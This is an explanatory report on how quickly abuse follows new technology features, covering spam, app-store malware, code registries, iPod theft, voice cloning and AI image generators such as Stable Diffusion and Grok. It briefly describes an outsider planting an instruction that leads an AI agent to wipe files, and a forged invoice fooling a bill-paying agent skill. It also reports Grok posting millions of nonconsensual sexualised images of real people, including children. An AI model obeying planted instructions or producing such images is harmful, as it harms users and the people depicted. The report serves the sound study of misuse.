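# How Quickly Abuse Follows New Technology Features, and How to Forecast It

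## What counts as abuse, and when does the clock start?

Technology abuse is the deliberate use of a product or feature to harm, defraud or exploit people. Criminals began abusing some features within days of launch and others only after years, and they have hardly abused a few at all. This delay matters most to the people who build safeguards. A company may launch first and add protections later if it can count on two years before abuse begins, but not if it has only a week. Criminologists studied this problem in everyday goods such as cars and phones long before AI products were on sale.

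### The crime harvest

Manufacturers usually design a product without thinking about crime, thefts or frauds follow, and the manufacturers then add security, often because a government insists. The British criminologist Ken Pease called this pattern the "crime harvest". Paul Ekblom, then a researcher at Britain's Home Office, took up the idea in the article *Future Imperfect* (winter 2001–02). He called reacting after the harvest the least desirable course. He thought it better to spot new tricks early and warn others, and best to anticipate them.

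Mobile phones are the standard example, and *The Prevention of Mobile Phone Theft* (Mailley, 2011) gives the British dates. The country's first mobile call took place in 1985. In 1995 the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported concern about a rise in thefts and about cloning, in which a fraudster copies one phone's identity onto another so that the victim pays for the calls. Phones were involved in 8% of recorded robberies in 1998/99 and 28% in 2000/01. The British networks did not all join a shared blacklist of stolen handsets until November 2002. Every phone transmits a serial number when it connects, and the network refuses service if that number is on the blacklist.

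Thieves responded by reprogramming the serial numbers. *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015) cites an estimate that at least 5% and perhaps 8% of the phones in use in Britain had altered serial numbers. The next remedy was the kill switch, which lets an owner disable a stolen phone remotely. Farrell warned that thieves might get around that by reprogramming too.

Even in this well-documented case, the lag is hard to pin down. The shared blacklist came seventeen years after the first call, but nobody knows how soon someone first stole or cloned a phone. If thefts were already rising in 1995, ten years after the first call, the first theft came earlier, so ten years is only an upper limit. The crime harvest also doesn't imply any particular speed. In Ekblom's opening example, a borough introduces wheeled rubbish bins, and within weeks burglars are using them to climb garden walls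 and store loot.

### Which acts count

Abuse takes two forms. A person may use a feature against others, as when a fraudster uses a voice-cloning program to imitate a grandson in trouble. Or a person may exploit the feature's users, as when a thief snatches a phone or hides password-stealing code in an add-on that customers install.

Both forms require that somebody meant the harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. They concede that "harmful" is a contested word and keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. Anyone who counts abuses has to do the same, or the count will depend on their politics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise separates malicious use from malfunctions, in which a system fails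 to operate as its developer or user intended. If an AI system wipes a customer's files through its own error, it has malfunctioned, but if an outsider planted the instruction that led it to wipe them, the same loss is abuse. The two cases can look identical until someone examines the logs.

Criminologists' categories of AI crime only partly match this definition. *Artificial intelligence and crime* (Hayward and Maas, 2021) distinguishes crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Crimes with AI are clearly abuse. Crimes against AI count when they exploit the people who rely on the system. Anything an AI system does without a person intending the harm does not count. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026), an essay for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, adapts an older classification of cybercrime and describes crimes by autonomous AI as still to come. Its heading "crimes against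 the machine" covers both hackers who use AI to write malware and saboteurs who corrupt an AI system's training data, so totals from the two schemes cannot be compared directly.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human oversight, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent a new ability. Under the Agent Skills standard, it is a folder containing a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that the agent loads when a task requires it. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, are available for anyone to download and run without the developer's supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall such a model after releasing it, and that users can remove its safeguards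 more easily.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Release is the day a feature becomes available to the general public, whether by launch, open download or leak. A closed trial with invited testers is not a release, so if a tester commits fraud with the feature during the trial, the lag from release to abuse is negative. A leak starts the clock even if the official launch is months away, so counting from the launch date would make any abuse in between seem to precede the release.

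Some features have more than one plausible starting date. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the company created skills to extend what its Claude models could do, and on 18 December 2025 it published the format as an open standard for use across platforms. The clock starts at the original launch for people who use Claude, but for people who use another company's agent it starts when that agent begins to accept skills. A list that mixes these dates will show differences in lag that don't reflect how quickly criminals acted.

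The clock can stop at either first recorded abuse or large-scale abuse, so interpreting a lag requires knowing which one it runs to. First recorded abuse is the earliest dated case of real abuse in a reliable source. Researchers' demonstrations do not count, because they show only that an attack is possible. Large-scale abuse begins when abusers have targeted at least 1,000 people, produced at least 1,000 harmful items, or breached at least 10 organisations. These numbers are a working choice. Maras notes that there are no globally agreed categories of AI crime or criteria for measuring it, so there is no official threshold to use. The three thresholds are also not equally easy to reach. One person with an image generator can make 1,000 images in a day, but a phone thief would need many years to rob 1,000 people.

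### What distorts a measured lag

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a "Misuse Chain" in which somebody acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the harm reaches people, and others respond. Most public records are created at the response stage. Delays in the earlier steps therefore lengthen the actual lag, while slow detection and publication lengthen only the recorded lag.

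Detection can fail because victims do not know that AI was used against them. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Someone who loses money to such a call may report an ordinary impostor. Open-weight models make detection harder, since people run them outside any environment that the developer monitors. Official statistics are little help because, as *Innovation and Crime Prevention* (Ekblom and Pease, 2014) explains, the police keep using the same crime label while the method changes. They record a fraud the same way whether a person or a program made the call.

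The recorded lag can also be too short. In cases where AI was only suspected, Maras writes only that victims "claimed" to have heard a relative's voice. If a human mimic made one of those calls and a newspaper blamed voice cloning, the record would date voice-cloning abuse too early.

Many victims who do notice the abuse don't report it. According to Mailley, only about half of the victims of phone theft in Britain told the police. One group of researchers estimated that police in England and Wales recorded 330,000 phone thefts and attempted thefts, but when they also used surveys, they estimated about 710,000 thefts. Survey results varied, partly because the surveys covered different people: around 1% of respondents in the main national crime survey had had a phone stolen, compared with 5% in one survey of schoolchildren and almost 12% in another. Farrell adds that uninsured victims gain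 little by reporting. With AI-enabled fraud, embarrassment is another reason not to report. False reports inflate the police figures, but Mailley estimates that they make up only 10 to 20% of recorded phone thefts, too few to offset the thefts that go unreported.

Publication takes further time. Maras finds that public knowledge of AI crime rests on criminal cases, government press releases and news reports. A criminal case becomes visible when someone is arrested or charged, which may be long after the act. Good sources give the date of the act, so researchers can correct for the lag. Many others say only "recently", and researchers have to use the article's date instead.

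Some features have no recorded abuse yet. Suppose a feature came out in January and a search at the end of June finds no abuse. We then know only that the first recorded abuse, if it ever comes, will come more than six months after release. Statisticians call a case like this censored, meaning that observation ended before the event had happened. Leaving such features out of the data makes abuse look faster than it is, because only features that have already been abused remain. Counting them as safe is also wrong, because some will be abused later. Some statistical methods can include these features by treating the six months as a minimum lag.

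Lists of cases also tend to leave out censored cases from the start. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most evidence on AI-generated fakes comes from incident databases, which collect cases that somebody found worth reporting. Such lists will include releases like that of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anderljung and Hazell recount that a member of the US Congress called for an investigation into its misuse one month after its release. The lists will omit a feature released the same week that harmed nobody. They can therefore show how quickly abuse followed in the cases where it occurred, but not the base rate, which is the share of comparable launches that saw abuse within a given time, because the launches without abuse are missing from the denominator. Estimating the base rate requires starting with a list of releases and looking up what happened to each.

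### One feature, three lags

The answers can differ widely. Suppose a company releases a skill that lets an AI agent pay its owner's bills.

| Date | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | The company releases the skill to the public | 0 |
| 4 March 2030 | Security researchers demonstrate that a forged invoice can fool it | 3 |
| 8 March 2030 | A fraudster uses a forged invoice to take one customer's money | 7 |
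| 1 July 2030 | A newspaper reports the theft, the first public account of any | 122 |
| 1 March 2031 | The number of customers targeted reaches 1,000 | 365 |

The clock stops at the theft on 8 March, not at the demonstration four days earlier. If the newspaper gives the date of the theft, the lag to first recorded abuse is one week. If the article dates the customer's loss only to "this spring", an analyst may have to use the publication date, which makes the lag four months. The lag to large-scale abuse is a year. An analyst who searched on 1 June 2030 would have found no abuse and entered the skill as a censored case with a minimum lag of three months, although the first theft had happened twelve weeks earlier.

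Each figure suits a different decision. The company's engineers had a week to fix the flaw before anyone lost money. A bank that warns its customers only after press reports appear would have started in July. A police force deciding when it will need extra fraud investigators cares mainly about the year, and its own records would probably put that milestone later. If only half of victims come forward, as with stolen phones in Britain, the police receive their thousandth report after fraudsters have robbed about 2,000 people.

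## How long did abuse take to reach email and app stores?

The first recorded mass advertisement by email came about six years after email began, and large-scale junk mail took up to 24 years. Fake banking apps appeared in Google's app store 14 months after it opened. Apple's store opened three months before Google's, but its first widely reported malicious app took four years to appear. The table also covers Usenet, an early network of public message boards; npm and PyPI, the registries where programmers download JavaScript and Python code; and Apple's iPod music player, a target for street robbers.

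| Product | Release | Lag to first recorded abuse | Lag to large-scale abuse | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Early 1972, on a closed network | 6 years (May 1978) | At most 24 years (1996) | Dates good, but the 1978 message is a debatable case of abuse |
| Usenet | 1979 | About 9 years (May 1988) | 14 to 15 years (April 1994) | Good, apart from a rough start date |
| Google's Android Market | October 2008 | 14 months (December 2009) | 28 months (March 2011) | Fair for the first lag, good for the second |
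| Apple's App Store | July 2008 | 4 years (July 2012) | At most 7 years (September 2015) | Poor for the first lag, fair for the second |
| npm | January 2010 | 7½ years (July 2017) | 8½ years (July 2018) | Fair; the first lag may be too long |
| PyPI | 2003 | 14 years (2017) | No reliable date | Poor |
| iPod | November 2001 | At most 3 years (2004) | Perhaps 4 years (2005) | Poor; nobody kept a national count |

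### Email and Usenet

In autumn 1971, Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, sent the first email from one computer to another over the ARPANET, the US government's research network. He recalls in *The First Email Message* that the two machines stood side by side. The firm distributed his email program to other ARPANET sites in early 1972, according to *Email Innovation Timeline* (Feinler and Vittal, 2022).

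The early 1972 release was not strictly public, because only people at connected institutions could use the network. Feinler and Vittal date the first email service for home users to February 1979. Measuring from that date would give a negative lag, because the first abuse had already happened on the ARPANET. Early 1972 is the more informative starting point, because senders and potential victims at many sites shared the feature from then on.

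The best-known early case is a mailing by the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in May 1978. Templeton, in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, reprints the message and draws on an interview with Gary Thuerk, the marketer behind it. Thuerk wanted to invite people on the American west coast to see a new computer and took their addresses from a printed directory of ARPANET users. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses and pushed the rest into the body of the message, so he and a colleague sent it again to the people they had missed. Hayes (2003), in *Spam, Spam, Spam, Lovely Spam*, puts the total at 600 recipients, which is too few to count as large-scale abuse. The date is certain to within two days, since the header gives 1 May, the official complaint gives 2 May, and a receiving computer logged the message on 3 May.

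Whether the mailing was abuse is less clear. It broke the rule that the ARPANET was for government business, and one user at the University of Utah complained that it had shut down his computer, whose disks were almost full. But it advertised a real product, nobody lost money, and some recipients thought the news relevant. Thuerk maintained decades later that he had done nothing wrong. An earlier candidate, from 1971, is weaker still. A system administrator at MIT sent an anti-war message to every user of a single shared computer, but he was authorised to write to them all, and the message never crossed a network.

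If abuse must involve an attempt to take people's money, the relevant case is on Usenet, whose message boards, called newsgroups, began in 1979. Templeton, in *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse*, describes a user who posted a plea for money to as many newsgroups as he could find on 24 May 1988, claiming that his college fund was running out. Templeton suspects a scam but does not prove one.

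Jon Postel, one of the ARPANET's leading engineers, warned about junk mail in 1975, more than two years before the DEC mailing, but his warning would have been a poor guide to when it would arrive. After the DEC mailing, the agency that ran the ARPANET telephoned Thuerk's boss to complain, and Templeton thinks the hostile reaction probably kept the problem from recurring for many years. Such a reaction could work because the network was small enough for its managers to identify a sender, reach his employer and, if necessary, close his account.

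Those conditions disappeared once businesses and the general public came online. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded NSFNET, a main trunk line of the early internet, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* allowed announcements of new products for research or teaching "but not advertising of any kind". Sources disagree about when the restrictions ended. Feinler and Vittal date permission for commercial use to 9 December 1991, while Hayes puts the change in 1993. Press (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, notes that the NSF's website gave March 1991, although a policy text dated June 1992 contradicts that date.

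Whichever date is right, large-scale abuse followed within a few years. On 12 April 1994 Canter & Siegel, a law firm in Phoenix, advertised its services for the US "green card" immigration lottery on about 6,000 Usenet newsgroups. The firm never sent the advertisement as email, although people often call it the first email spam. It wasn't the first mass posting on Usenet either, since a religious message had gone to every newsgroup that January. Usenet was an easier target than email because its list of newsgroups was public, while email had no central directory. Canter & Siegel needed only a short program to post to all the newsgroups. Usenet users flooded the firm's phones and fax machine, and the firm lost its internet access. The lawyers responded by announcing a consulting business to post such advertisements for others.

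Email spam had targeted more than 1,000 people by 1996 at the latest. In January of that year, the internet provider America Online (AOL) sent a letter of complaint to Cyber Promotions, an advertising agency that was sending unsolicited email to AOL's customers, and the two companies were soon suing each other. *Cyber Promotions, Inc. vs. America Online, Inc* (Weiner, 1996), the federal judge's opinion in the case, records AOL's claim that the agency sent its customers millions of messages a day. The judge did not need to test that figure, but both companies agreed that the mailings took place, and the court received a stream of letters from angry customers, so the agency must have targeted far more than 1,000 people. Email spam probably reached that scale somewhat earlier, between the green card advertisement and AOL's letter.

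By then senders had three things that Thuerk had lacked. They had a large audience, since AOL alone had about six million subscribers. They could send mail in bulk with little effort or expense, because programs collected addresses from Usenet posts, mailing-list software had existed for decades, and the receiving company bore much of the delivery cost. Thuerk's colleague had typed in his addresses by hand. Senders could also get paid for the mailings themselves, which Cyber Promotions sold as a service to clients offering get-rich-quick schemes, weight-loss products and phone sex. Expulsion was no longer effective either because, as Hayes notes, a sender thrown out by one provider could join another.

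Even small profits could make spam worthwhile, because each message cost almost nothing to send and a sender could make money from a tiny response rate. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion.

Spam passed half of all email at some point between late 2002 and mid-2003. The exact month depends on whose mail one measures:

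- The filtering company Postini reported that spam rose from 20% of the mail it monitored in January 2002 to 60% in December.
- MessageLabs, a competitor, reported 55.1% for May 2003, according to Pinsent Masons' *Most e-mail is now spam*.
- Brightmail, a third filtering company, reached 50% only in July 2003, according to ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2003).

The U.S. *Senate Report 108-102* put spam's share of email at over 46% that year, and Congress's findings in the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* put it at more than half, up from an estimated 7% in 2001. Hayes warned that most such statistics came from companies that sold spam filters and gained from making the problem look severe. The share in his own inbox was 26%. Half of the respondents to a Pew Internet & American Life Project survey said they got no spam in their work accounts. Still, all three companies measured a steep rise over the same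 two years. This peak growth came three decades after email's release and years after large-scale abuse began.

### App stores

Apple's App Store opened on 10 July 2008. Apple's staff reviewed each app before publication, and an unmodified iPhone would run only software that Apple had approved. Google's Android Market opened on 22 October 2008 and let developers publish at once after paying a $25 registration fee. Google relied mainly on users' ratings and complaints to identify bad apps, and removed them after publication.

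The first fake banking apps in Android Market became public in December 2009, when First Tech Credit Union, an American lender, warned its customers about one. A developer using the name Droid09 had uploaded apps for dozens of banks without their permission, and Google removed them. No public evidence showed that the apps had captured passwords, and some may have only opened the bank's website. They were still deceptive, because customers paid for what looked like their own bank's product. The 14-month lag is measured to the public warning, so the true lag is probably a little shorter.

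The first large malware wave, known as DroidDream, followed on 1 March 2011. Criminals had copied more than 50 legitimate apps, added code that could take control of a phone, and published the copies under other developers' names. Estimates of downloads ranged from 50,000 to more than 200,000. Even the lowest is fifty times the threshold for large-scale abuse, so the 28-month lag is among the most reliable in the table. Google deleted the apps from people's phones remotely. As in other crime harvests, the safeguards came after the losses. Google announced in February 2012 that it was scanning uploads automatically, and disclosed in March 2015 that staff had begun to review apps before publication.

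Apple's cases came later and are harder to classify. In July 2012 the security company Kaspersky reported that an app called Find and Call was copying users' address books to a server, which then sent text messages promoting the app to everyone in them. Many accounts call it the first malware in Apple's store. The developer blamed a software bug, and if that was true, this was a malfunction and the first abuse came later. The first abuse may also have come earlier, because users had already complained about apps that collected phone numbers or contacts, though those developers' intentions were also unclear. In 2011 the security researcher Charlie Miller got an app with a hidden weakness past Apple's reviewers, but that was a demonstration, so it doesn't count as the first abuse.

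The first clearly large case in Apple's store was XcodeGhost, in September 2015. Attackers altered copies of Xcode, the program developers use to build iPhone apps, and offered them on Chinese download sites. Developers who used these copies unknowingly put the attackers' code into their own apps, and Apple's reviewers approved the apps. XcodeGhost affected 128 million users, according to internal Apple emails that became public in a later lawsuit. The seven years from the store's opening to XcodeGhost are an upper limit for the lag, since Find and Call may already have sent messages to more than 1,000 people.

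The contrast between the two stores is consistent with the idea that checks before publication delay abuse, but two stores are too few to establish it. Find and Call was also in Google's store, so Apple's reviewers did not catch everything that Google missed. No public record shows how many malicious apps Apple rejected in its early years, so nobody can tell whether criminals tried and failed or mostly didn't try. Most of the dates come from security companies, which look hardest where they have customers to protect.

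### Code registries

npm and PyPI had even fewer checks than Android Market, yet their first recorded abuse took longer to appear than that of either app store. Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They download ready-made packages, and anyone with a free account could publish one in either registry without review. Marketplaces for AI agents' skills distribute strangers' code in much the same way.

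In July 2017 someone uploaded about 40 packages to npm with names resembling those of popular packages. One of them, crossenv, imitated cross-env. When a programmer installed it by mistake, it sent the attacker the settings stored on the programmer's computer, which often include passwords. npm's staff removed the packages on 1 August after a user noticed, and estimated that at most 50 people had really installed crossenv. Large-scale abuse came a year later, in July 2018, when an attacker took over the account of a developer who maintained eslint-scope, a widely used package, and published a version that stole login credentials. npm's staff calculated that the attacker could have obtained credentials for about 4,500 accounts.

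PyPI's first case is more doubtful. In September 2017 Slovakia's National Security Authority reported ten packages with misspelled names that had been in the registry since June. The packages sent back little more than the user's name and the computer's name, so a curious researcher could have uploaded them rather than an attacker. The long lags may also reflect how few people were looking for malicious packages. Those that researchers have since collected from npm, PyPI and a similar registry for the Ruby language go back to November 2015, which could shorten npm's lag by almost two years. Even then, npm would have gone more than five years without review and without a recorded attack, so a lack of checks evidently isn't enough to bring abuse quickly.

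### iPods

Stealing an iPod took no technical skill, but there was still a delay. Apple began selling the player in November 2001. *Is There an iCrime Wave?* (Roman and Chalfin, 2007), a study for the Urban Institute, linked it to a rise in American robberies in 2005 and 2006. The San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system recorded 4 iPod robberies in 2004, 102 in 2005 and 193 in 2006. The first iPod robbery may well have happened before 2004, so three years is an upper limit on the delay before the first robbery.

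iPod sales rose at about the same time as robberies. Apple had sold 3.7 million iPods by spring 2004, more than 42 million by the end of 2005 and almost 90 million by the end of 2006. iPods were attractive targets because the earphone cords showed who was carrying one. They also had almost no protection against theft and, unlike phones, no subscription that a company could cancel. Roman and Chalfin reasoned that if iPods were driving the increase, robbery should have grown faster than other property crime, and most among the young. Robbery did rise by 9% over the two years while theft fell by 6%, and robbery arrests in 2005 rose by 11.4% among under-18s but by only 1.1% among adults.

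That is still weak evidence that iPods caused the increase. National crime data listed stolen iPods simply as "merchandise", and Roman and Chalfin themselves call the relationship "purely correlational". They calculated that if robbers took just one in every 1,960 new iPods, that would account for all of the roughly 40,000 additional robberies, but this shows only that the explanation is possible. Homicides also rose, which iPod robberies explain less easily.

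The date of large-scale abuse is therefore an inference. The three years of Bay Area counts total 299 robberies, well short of 1,000 victims. The best hint that the national total passed 1,000 in 2005 comes from New York's subway. Major felonies there rose by 18.3% in the first three months of that year, but would have fallen by 3% without thefts of phones and iPods. These figures combine the two devices, so they don't show how many victims lost an iPod.

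## How long did abuse take to reach voice cloning and image generators?

Abuse of AI voice cloning and image generation usually began within days of release. Large-scale abuse followed within about a year for four of the six tools in the table, and within days for Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

| Tool | Release | Lag to first recorded abuse | Lag to large-scale abuse | First notable safeguard afterwards |
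|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeApp, a face-swapping program | January 2018 | Negative: similar abuse began in late 2017 | At most 11 months | Reddit closed the main forum in February 2018 |
| DeepNude, an "undressing" app | 23 June 2019 | Probably under 4 days, but no dated first victim | At most 13 months | The developer withdrew it after 4 days |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Leak in August 2022; official release on 22 August | Days after the leak, and 5 days before the official release | At most 13 months | A version trained on filtered images after 3 months |
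| ElevenLabs' voice cloning | 23 January 2023 | At most 7 days | At most 12 months | Cloning for paying customers only, within days of the first reports |
| Sora 2, a video generator | 30 September 2025, by invitation | Days | No reliable count | A block on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after 16 days |
| Grok's image editing on X | 29 December 2025 | At most 2 days | Probably about 3 days | Paying users only, after 10 or 11 days |

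The four lags of about a year were probably less alike than they look. Each ends at the first date with a usable count, and abuse may have reached that scale months earlier. Grok posted its images in public, so researchers could count them almost as they appeared.

### Voice cloning

Fraudsters may have used cloned voices well before the technology became popular. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company, and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The Wall Street Journal reported the theft that August, citing the company's insurer, whose fraud expert believed the thieves had used commercial voice software. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates described a similar $35 million theft from January 2020. A skilled mimic could have made the calls in both cases. Nobody has publicly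 identified a program used in either theft, so the lag between its release and its abuse can't be measured.

The first case with good dates involves ElevenLabs, a start-up that opened a test version of its speech software to the public on 23 January 2023. A user could upload a short recording of someone's voice, type a text and get audio of that voice reading it. A week later, on 30 January, the technology site Motherboard reported that users of the message board 4chan were sharing clips of celebrities' voices reading racist and abusive texts. In one, the voice of the actress Emma Watson read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

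The evidence linking those clips to ElevenLabs is good but incomplete. One of the 4chan posts linked to the company's website. The same day, the company announced that it was seeing more and more misuse of voice cloning, but it didn't say which clips came from its software. Within days it limited cloning to paying customers, whose payment details would make them easier to trace.

That limit did not prevent the best-documented large case. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general estimated that there were 5,000 to 25,000 calls, and even the lower figure is five times the threshold for large-scale abuse. The calls came 363 days after ElevenLabs opened its tool.

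Few cases of AI abuse are linked so firmly to a specific tool. The political consultant Steve Kramer admitted commissioning the calls, and the magician he paid to make the recording told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs. The security company Pindrop analysed the audio and also concluded that it was made with ElevenLabs. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, but he deliberately deceived thousands of voters, so the calls count as abuse whatever his motive.

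Large-scale voice abuse probably began before the robocall. In October 2023 a scam advertisement on TikTok used a fake version of the YouTube star MrBeast to offer $2 iPhones. It probably reached more than 1,000 people, but no public evidence shows which program its makers used. Public evidence about the tools is also missing for newer cases. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, lists a September 2026 campaign in which a network linked to Russia used cloned celebrity voices against Democratic candidates for the US Senate. Researchers identified the network but not the voice tool. Election deepfakes of this kind have been rarer than many people forecast.

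Official fraud figures do not show how common voice cloning has become. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, up about 13% from about $2.6 billion in 2022, the last year before ElevenLabs' release. There was no sudden jump, but these totals include losses from scams by phone, email and text message, and cloned voices could have replaced human impostors in many calls without changing the total much.

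### Image tools that users had to adapt

Sexual deepfakes began in late 2017, when a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos into which he had inserted the faces of famous actresses. He had built his program from free machine-learning software, including TensorFlow, which Google had released in November 2015. The lag from that release to the first recorded abuse was about two years, but TensorFlow is a general toolkit, and somebody first had to work out how to swap faces with it.

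In January 2018 another Reddit user released FakeApp, which let people without programming skills do the same. They still needed many pictures of the victim, a powerful graphics card and hours of computing time. Reddit closed the main forum for these videos on 7 February 2018, but people continued to make them elsewhere. The company Deeptrace counted 7,964 deepfake videos online in December 2018 and 14,678 in 2019, of which 96% were pornographic. Even if only one in seven of the 2018 videos was pornographic, there were more than 1,000 pornographic deepfakes by the end of that year. At its peak in 2023, the forum Mr. Deepfakes alone held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, according to research cited in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

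In August 2022, Stability AI gave just over a thousand researchers early access to Stable Diffusion, its open-weight model for generating images from written descriptions. Someone leaked the model on 4chan before the public release, which Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dates to 22 August. Users there were soon making pornographic images of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August, but relies on a single news article. By 24 August, Reddit had banned several forums that were distributing such images, according to the OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022).

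Making these images took little adaptation. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reports that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. Stability AI included a program that blocked offensive images, but ActuIA notes that users could switch it off. Celebrities were also easy targets because the model was trained on many pictures of them. To depict a private person, users generally had to train the model further on pictures of that person.

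For AI-generated sexual images of children, the recorded lag depends heavily on the source. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery online, first saw examples in spring 2023, more than six months after Stable Diffusion's release. But Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023), in *Generative ML and CSAM*, drew on a study of online communities devoted to this material and found that realistic computer-generated images had become steadily more common there since August 2022, though they still made up less than 1% of the files in the sample. The abuse therefore probably began within weeks of the release, months before the IWF saw it.

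The first count large enough to meet the threshold came from a single dark web forum. According to the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), users posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The study took place in September 2023, which gives the upper limit of 13 months. The link to Stable Diffusion is uncertain because the IWF did not trace each image to a model. Still, perpetrators could download everything they needed and work offline, which fits Stable Diffusion and its modified versions better than services that run on a company's own computers.

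Stability AI's later safeguards did not affect copies of Stable Diffusion that people already had. In November 2022 it released a version trained on data filtered to remove sexual images, and in July 2023 it made another update to block some of the worst content. Users could keep the older version, as Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* points out. Adaptation has also become easier. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes single applications that now combine functions that once required perpetrators to have several tools and some technical skill.

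### Image tools that produced abuse as released

DeepNude could be abused without any adaptation because it was built to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its anonymous developer put the app on sale on 23 June 2019. Motherboard reported on it three days later, and he withdrew it the next day, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. Any use on a woman who had not agreed was abuse, so the first case probably occurred within those four days, although nobody recorded it. Copies survived, and the security company Sensity later studied an automated account on the messaging service Telegram that offered the same function and apparently ran on DeepNude's code. By July 2020, the account's users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

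OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with a phone app. New users in the United States and Canada needed an invitation, so this was not quite a public release, but people downloaded the app a million times in less than five days. OpenAI let living people decide who could put their likeness into a video, but this rule did not protect the dead. Within days newspapers were reporting violent and racist videos, and some users made degrading clips of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI blocked videos of King on 16 October after his estate complained. We don't know how long large-scale abuse took to appear, because no reliable count of harmful Sora videos exists and people may disagree about whether mocking a dead public figure is abuse.

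The Grok case is much clearer. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs, according to an Independent article republished by Newswav. A user could ask Grok's account to undress the person in someone else's photograph, and the account would post the result publicly. Conger and colleagues found that these requests arrived in large numbers from late December. They surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

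In May 2025 the news site 404 Media had already reported that people were asking Grok to remove women's clothes in photographs on X, and that it often produced images of the women in underwear. Measured from the release of Grok's earlier image functions, the lag to first recorded abuse is months rather than days. The December feature made an existing form of abuse much easier, and Musk's post advertised the feature to a very large audience.

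Grok's safeguards arrived in stages. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" from the chatbot's account. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, and on 14 January it announced a ban on editing real people into revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of Grok's posts, and 29% of these were still on X on 15 January, the day after X announced the ban, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

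### Why the Grok estimates differ

The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The CCDH estimated three million sexualised images of men, women and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported only proportions of a sample.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
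| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | More than 20,000 |
| What the researchers counted | Sexual images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | People in minimal clothing |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Total to which they applied the share | 4.4 million | 4.6 million | None |
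| Estimate | 1.8 million | 3.0 million | None |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to decide whether those images were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The CCDH also used AI to sort its sample of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days.

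Most of the gap between the two totals comes from what the researchers counted. The CCDH's three million included almost two million images of women, close to the Times's 1.8 million. AI Forensics' figures are fairly consistent with these. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal clothing, so about 43% of all the images in its sample showed women dressed that way. The CCDH's longer period explains little of the gap, since applying its 65% share to the Times's count of all images would still give about 2.9 million.

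Sampling error matters even less, because a random sample of 20,000 puts the 65% share within about one percentage point of the true value, provided that the AI classified the images correctly. The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it rests on only 101 examples. Sampling error alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who looked 18 or younger, four times the CCDH's share, but it included 18-year-olds and didn't require the image to be sexual.

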